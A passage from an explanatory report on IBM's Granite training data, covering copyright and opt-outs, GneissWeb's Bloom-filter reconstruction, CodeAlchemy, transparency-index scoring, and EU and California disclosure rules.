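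IBM's crawler, IBMCrawlerBot, checks every address against robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. This check covers only the pages that IBM collects itself. Common Crawl's crawler collected FineWeb's pages, so pages from a publisher that blocks only IBMCrawlerBot can still end up in Granite's data. FineWeb also uses snapshots going back to 2013, and blocking crawlers today doesn't remove a publisher's pages from old snapshots.

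Finally, every dataset goes through data clearance, a technical, business and governance review. Staff record the dataset's owner, intended use, restrictions and any personal information, along with its licence "if available". *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that found licences missing for more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites. Clearance applies to whole datasets. A reviewer can approve FineWeb as a source but can't review the rights to each of its billions of pages.

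### Did IBM avoid copyrighted content?

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In the United States and most other countries, copyright covers original writing as soon as someone writes it down, without registration. Most recent web pages are therefore under copyright, including the museum page from the earlier examples. IBM names FineWeb as its largest public source and DCLM-Baseline as its second largest. Both come from Common Crawl, and none of the filters that Hugging Face describes for FineWeb checks who owns a page.

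IBM also pays to license data from IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals. This is a good way to use copyrighted text, but it means IBM still uses some.

The researchers may have meant *pirated* content. That would fit the blocklist and the 13-billion-parameter report, in which IBM presents its corpus as an alternative to public collections that critics had faulted for containing pirated material. The distinction also matters legally. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a US federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Keeping pirate sites out of its data therefore reduces a company's legal risk, and IBM has described its precautions in more detail than many developers have.

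But most of the web is neither pirated nor openly licensed, and IBM doesn't explain in its documents on what basis it uses this text. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) records scores of zero for disclosing the copyright and licence status of Granite's data, because reviewers couldn't tell what was copyrighted or licensed. The newer index, in which IBM got full marks for all 20 questions about data, no longer includes a question about copyright status.

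The data-labelling company Kili Technology reviewed IBM's documents for the latest Granite models in September 2026. It found no statement in the release posts, model cards or documentation about the licensing of Common Crawl text or how IBM handled opt-outs. Kili's *Data Story* estimates that Common Crawl made up about 59% of the first 10 trillion tokens of pretraining for Granite 4.2, based on the mix that IBM published for Granite 4.1.

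### What the Apache licence and the indemnity cover

IBM labels the GneissWeb release Apache 2.0. That license applies to the things IBM made, such as classifiers, notebooks and ablation models. Anyone who runs the recipe on FineWeb also gets newspaper articles, blog posts and other pages that IBM doesn't own and can't license, and running the recipe doesn't change who holds the rights to them.

Hugging Face released FineWeb under ODC-By, an open database licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the rights in the individual texts. IBM seems to recognise this problem, since it gives "licensing restrictions" as its reason for not distributing Granite's training data.

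According to Soule and Bergmann, IBM also protects customers by covering, without limit, third-party intellectual property claims over text that Granite generates on watsonx.ai, IBM's paid platform. This gives IBM a strong financial reason to be careful with its data.

IBM's indemnity isn't evidence that the data contains no copyrighted text. A company may offer an indemnity because it thinks lawsuits are unlikely or that it would win them. IBM's also depends on where the model runs. The terms that Soule and Bergmann describe don't cover a company that downloads the same Granite weights and runs them on its own computers, or one that trains a new model on GneissWeb.

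Developers can avoid the question by using only text with clear permission. Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a corpus of 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets but used unlicensed text.

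Even this approach has errors, because people sometimes repost others' work under an open licence they had no right to grant. It also yields much less text. Granite 3.0's pretraining used six times as many tokens as the larger of the two Common Pile runs, so IBM would have to repeat openly licensed text many times or train on far less text.

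## Can outsiders see or rebuild the data behind Granite?

Anyone can download the Common Pile, because its texts carry open licences. IBM doesn't distribute the text of GneissWeb. Instead, IBM published what people need to select it from FineWeb, which Hugging Face hosts:

- IBM's fastText classifiers for quality and for the four subjects
- the matching Data Prep Kit transforms
- a notebook that runs the whole recipe
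- a Bloom filter with the identifiers of GneissWeb's documents, and a notebook that applies it
- nine ablation models with 7 billion parameters, three each for GneissWeb, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu

Outsiders can use the models to rerun IBM's benchmarks or try new ones without paying for training. To get the text, they can either run the whole recipe or use the Bloom filter. Running the recipe takes a lot of computing because it means deduplicating and scoring 15 trillion tokens, but it lets them change the thresholds, for instance to make a smaller and cleaner set for the end of pretraining. Using the Bloom filter is much quicker, but they have to keep IBM's choices.

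### Rebuilding GneissWeb with the Bloom filter

Each FineWeb document has an identifier that comes from Common Crawl. A Bloom filter records a set of such identifiers without storing them. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a document, the software runs its identifier through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To test a document, the software calculates the positions again. If any is 0, the document is definitely not in the set, and if all are 1, it probably is.

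Mistakes happen because documents share positions. Suppose the museum's page sets positions 2, 5 and 9, and a gardening page sets 1, 5 and 7. A spam page with positions 2, 7 and 9 will pass the test, even though nobody added it.

IBM's filter takes up 28 GB, or 224 billion bits, compared with 44 TB for FineWeb. IBM doesn't give a false-positive rate in its description of the release, but a rough estimate is possible. With a well-chosen number of hash functions, the rate is about 0.62ᵇ, where *b* is the number of bits per document. If GneissWeb's documents average 1,000 tokens, there are about 10 billion of them, so each gets 22 bits and the rate is 0.002%. If they average 500 tokens, each gets 11 bits and the rate is about 0.5%. The recipe drops about half of FineWeb's documents, so even at the higher rate, the filter would let in only one unwanted document for every 200 correct ones.

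The missing deduplication matters more, because that step may account for more than half of GneissWeb's benchmark gain. The filter selects whole documents, so the text that users recover from FineWeb still contains the repeated passages that IBM cut. IBM recommends running the deduplication step on the filtered documents to get a much closer copy.

Even then, the text won't be identical, because IBM deduplicated before filtering. Suppose a legal notice appears first on a spam page and then on the museum's page. IBM's software would have kept the spam page's copy, cut the museum's and later dropped the spam page, leaving no copy in GneissWeb. Someone who filters first drops the spam page before deduplicating, so the notice stays on the museum's page. The result also depends on how the user splits the data into shards. Without IBM's text, nobody outside the company can measure the total difference.

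### Common Crawl's labels

In October 2025, Common Crawl added GneissWeb labels to its index of web pages. According to Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025), it used the Bloom filter to label quality and IBM's classifiers to label subjects. Users can combine these labels with others, such as language or country domain, to find, for example, high-quality medical pages from British sites. With a second set of labels, which covers whole hosts, users can find hosts that rank highly on a search-engine-style measure but have few pages that meet GneissWeb's standard.

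The labels also make it easier for site owners to check whether GneissWeb contains their pages. The museum could look up its web address instead of searching FineWeb and then testing the identifier.

A negative label is harder to interpret. FineWeb covers only English pages that passed Hugging Face's filters, so the Bloom filter leaves out good French pages as well as spam. Common Crawl also assigns a new identifier each time it collects a page, so a filter from February 2025 can't match records from later crawls. Common Crawl writes that it labelled every document in its crawls but doesn't explain how it dealt with newer ones.

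### Which Granite models used GneissWeb?

Rebuilding GneissWeb helps someone inspect Granite's data only if IBM trained Granite on it. On the GneissWeb page, IBM describes its Granite models as "trained from it", but this can't be true of every Granite model.

IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024) came out four months before GneissWeb. Its appendix lists 51 pretraining datasets, which do not include GneissWeb, and shows which of the two training stages used each one. The English web text came from FineWeb in the first stage, DCLM-Baseline in the second, and Webhose, a commercial supplier of web data, in both.

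Granite 4.0 has the clearest link to GneissWeb. Soule and Bergmann name GneissWeb as a source of Granite 4.0's 22-trillion-token corpus, along with DCLM, parts of an open corpus called TxT360, Wikipedia and "other enterprise-relevant sources", but they don't say how much came from each. One full copy of GneissWeb would make up 45% of that corpus, but IBM may have used far less. The European Open Source AI Index's *Granite* (2026), an independent entry last generated in April, lists the Granite 4.0 technical paper as forthcoming and records no datasheet.

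IBM published metadata about the Granite 4.0 models and datasets in JSON, which software can read. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* presents this as a first step towards a "bill of materials" for AI, which would list a model's datasets, code, hardware and processing steps. A company could then check a model's licences and origins automatically. Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, says software can't easily use ordinary model cards because "every model provider writes it differently". A common format makes disclosures easier to compare, but their value depends on what information IBM includes.

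For Granite 4.1, IBM disclosed amounts instead of names. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes five training phases totalling about 15 trillion tokens and gives percentages for the first four. Converted into trillions of tokens, they come to:

| Category | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 5.90 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| Code | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3.03 |
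| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.83 |
| Technical | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Other | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.46 |

These figures are unusually precise, but IBM names no pretraining dataset. The 5.9 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in the first phase could come from GneissWeb without repetition, but they could equally come from FineWeb or a corpus IBM has never described. From the second phase on, IBM uses a "high-quality" subset of Common Crawl but doesn't explain how it chose the pages.

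Granite 4.2 seems to share most of this data. Kili Technology found that IBM's technical post on 4.2 refers readers to the 4.1 write-up for the pretraining mix. IntuitionLabs quotes IBM's model card as saying that the smallest 4.2 model was "post-trained from Granite-4.1-3B-Base". IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* names only one pretraining source, a new set of 1 trillion tokens of synthetic code from a pipeline called CodeAlchemy. It is unclear where these tokens fit, because the published mix for 4.1 has only about 0.35 trillion tokens in its synthetic category. The rest would have to be part of the code category or an addition to the mix.

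### CodeAlchemy, the part that anyone can download

IBM has released CodeAlchemy's data, so outsiders can inspect this part of Granite's training material much more closely than the web text. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) explain in *CodeAlchemy* how they made the data from three public collections of code in 15 programming languages.

A language model first scored files from 0 to 10. Another step rewrote files that scored between 4 and 6, adding tests, documentation and error handling. Other parts of the pipeline used the files to create programming exercises, developers' requests and longer conversations with a coding assistant.

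The most unusual part records what programs do when they run. A language model added commands to each program that print its state at 15 to 25 points. The researchers then ran each program three times in an isolated environment and discarded it if the output was empty or differed between runs. This removed about 75% of the programs and left 1.3 million, each with a record of its execution.

The experiments show why it is useful to have the data itself. Gupta and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of raw code, rewritten code or an equal mix, and tested it on two sets of short Python problems:

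| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28.7 | 58.7 |
| Rewritten code | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| Half of each | 30.5 | 60.3 |

Training on rewritten code alone improved one score but cut the other to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that rewriting made the code too uniform for MBPP, whose problems vary more in style. A summary of the dataset would probably not have revealed this, but with the data, other teams can look for the cause and test their own mixes.

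The release includes the pipeline and its prompts. IBM Research's *IBM open sources CodeAlchemy, a massive synthetic dataset of high-quality code* puts the dataset at nearly 1 trillion tokens, while the paper's count is more than 500 billion, plus 350 billion tokens of reasoning. IBM Research doesn't state in either announcement whether the released dataset is the exact one used to train Granite 4.2. According to Kili Technology, the download leaves out the original source files, so anyone who wants to compare the code before and after rewriting has to get those separately.

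### What the transparency index rewards

IBM's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 64 out of 100 in 2024 to 95 in December 2025, while the average across developers fell from 58 to 40. IBM had the highest score and the largest improvement, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Granite 4.0 Achieves 2x Faster AI Inference Speeds*. The index's questions changed between the two editions, so the 31-point rise doesn't measure greater openness alone. The 2025 score is for Granite 3.3, so it doesn't cover the 2026 models, whose web data IBM describes in less detail.

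Some of the indicators on which IBM won points require little. One is whether a third party has direct access to the training data. IBM answered that no outsiders do except Red Hat employees and Schellman, a firm that audited IBM for ISO 42001 certification. Stanford CRFM defines a third party as a financially independent body, and IBM owns Red Hat, so only Schellman's access can justify the point. ISO 42001 is a standard for how a company manages AI. An auditor checking data for that standard may never ask what a hate-speech filter removed or whether the corpus contains a particular book, and independent researchers still can't check.

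The other indicator measures whether outsiders could replicate the data from IBM's description. IBM pointed to the appendix of the Granite 3.0 paper, where 22 of the 51 pretraining datasets are labeled "IBM-Curated". These include IBM's own selections of patents, court opinions and financial filings. An outsider can collect US patents but can't know which ones IBM kept. In its response to the index, IBM said that curated datasets without a link are not public. It still got the point, because the rules require a list of public and third-party data but nothing for data that the developer made itself. The list is useful, but it isn't enough to rebuild the corpus.

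IBM estimated that 80% of its non-code documents were in English and that 40% of all documents were about finance and business. It made both estimates before choosing how much of each dataset to use in training, so the text the model learned from may have had quite different proportions.

IBM also told the index that anyone can use the GneissWeb recipe to recreate the filtered Common Crawl data "leveraged in Granite model building". Neither the list of Granite 3.0 datasets nor IBM's answer about its five largest public sources supports that. The answer includes FineWeb but not GneissWeb. IBM may have counted GneissWeb as part of FineWeb. If it didn't, the claim fits Granite 4.0 better than the model under review.

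### How much should an open model disclose?

Granite's weights are open, but people disagree about whether open weights are enough to make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires open weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The code must include a full specification of how the developer processed and filtered the data. Developers don't have to release the data, since privacy or licensing rules may prevent it.

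*IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, a post on the initiative's forum, suggests that Data Prep Kit might show how IBM processed Granite's data. IBM had already claimed more in the Granite 3.0 paper, saying it had open-sourced its curation recipes for all datasets in the toolkit. But a full specification also needs the settings for each run, and IBM has withheld some of these, such as its cut-off for abusive language. The European Open Source AI Index also found no training code for Granite 4.0. On this evidence, Granite 4.0 falls short of the definition. GneissWeb comes much closer, because IBM names the dataset's source and publishes the code and classifiers.

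Some free-software advocates want developers to release the training data too. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Olmo 3 in November 2025, publishing about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Researchers can search such a corpus for test questions that leaked into training or measure what a filter removed, which they can't do with even a detailed description of the data.

The licensing restrictions that IBM cites are a convincing reason to withhold the text it buys. Its contract with Webhose doesn't even allow it to disclose the price. The restrictions are a weaker reason to withhold GneissWeb, since Hugging Face already distributes the larger corpus that contains it. IBM may simply not want to host billions of copyrighted pages itself, and the Bloom filter lets it avoid that.

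Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a summary of a dataset's composition shows what a developer included but not why, so the people affected can't challenge the decision. Orr adds that developers often make these decisions by trial and error, then describe them as an orderly sequence of steps.

The GneissWeb paper answers this objection better than most documentation because it reports rules that Emami Gohari and colleagues tried and rejected. For Granite 4.1, IBM gives the share of "high-quality" Common Crawl text but not the standard that text had to meet, which is the kind of gap Orr describes. But explaining the reasons for these choices doesn't tell a publisher whether IBM used its articles. That requires a list of what is in the data, which IBM hasn't provided for the 2026 models.

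### The summaries that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This applies even to open models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties. Under the official template, developers must name large datasets and the top 10% of crawled domains, and describe their processing methods and any synthetic data from other AI models. A summary for Granite 4.2 would therefore have to include several details missing from IBM's write-ups.

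The European Commission began supervising these duties on 2 August 2026. On 9 September, Kili Technology found no such summary for any Granite 4 model. IBM's model cards referred readers to a GitHub folder for the list of datasets, but a notice there read that the files were "currently being prepared". IBM may have published them since.

California's Training Data Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to give a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including copyrighted material, personal data and how they cleaned the data. Kili's review doesn't cover this law, so it doesn't show whether IBM has complied. Even if IBM has, the summary might not tell outsiders much. Orr describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad source types, such as public internet text and licensed datasets. IBM has already disclosed more than that about Granite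 4.1.
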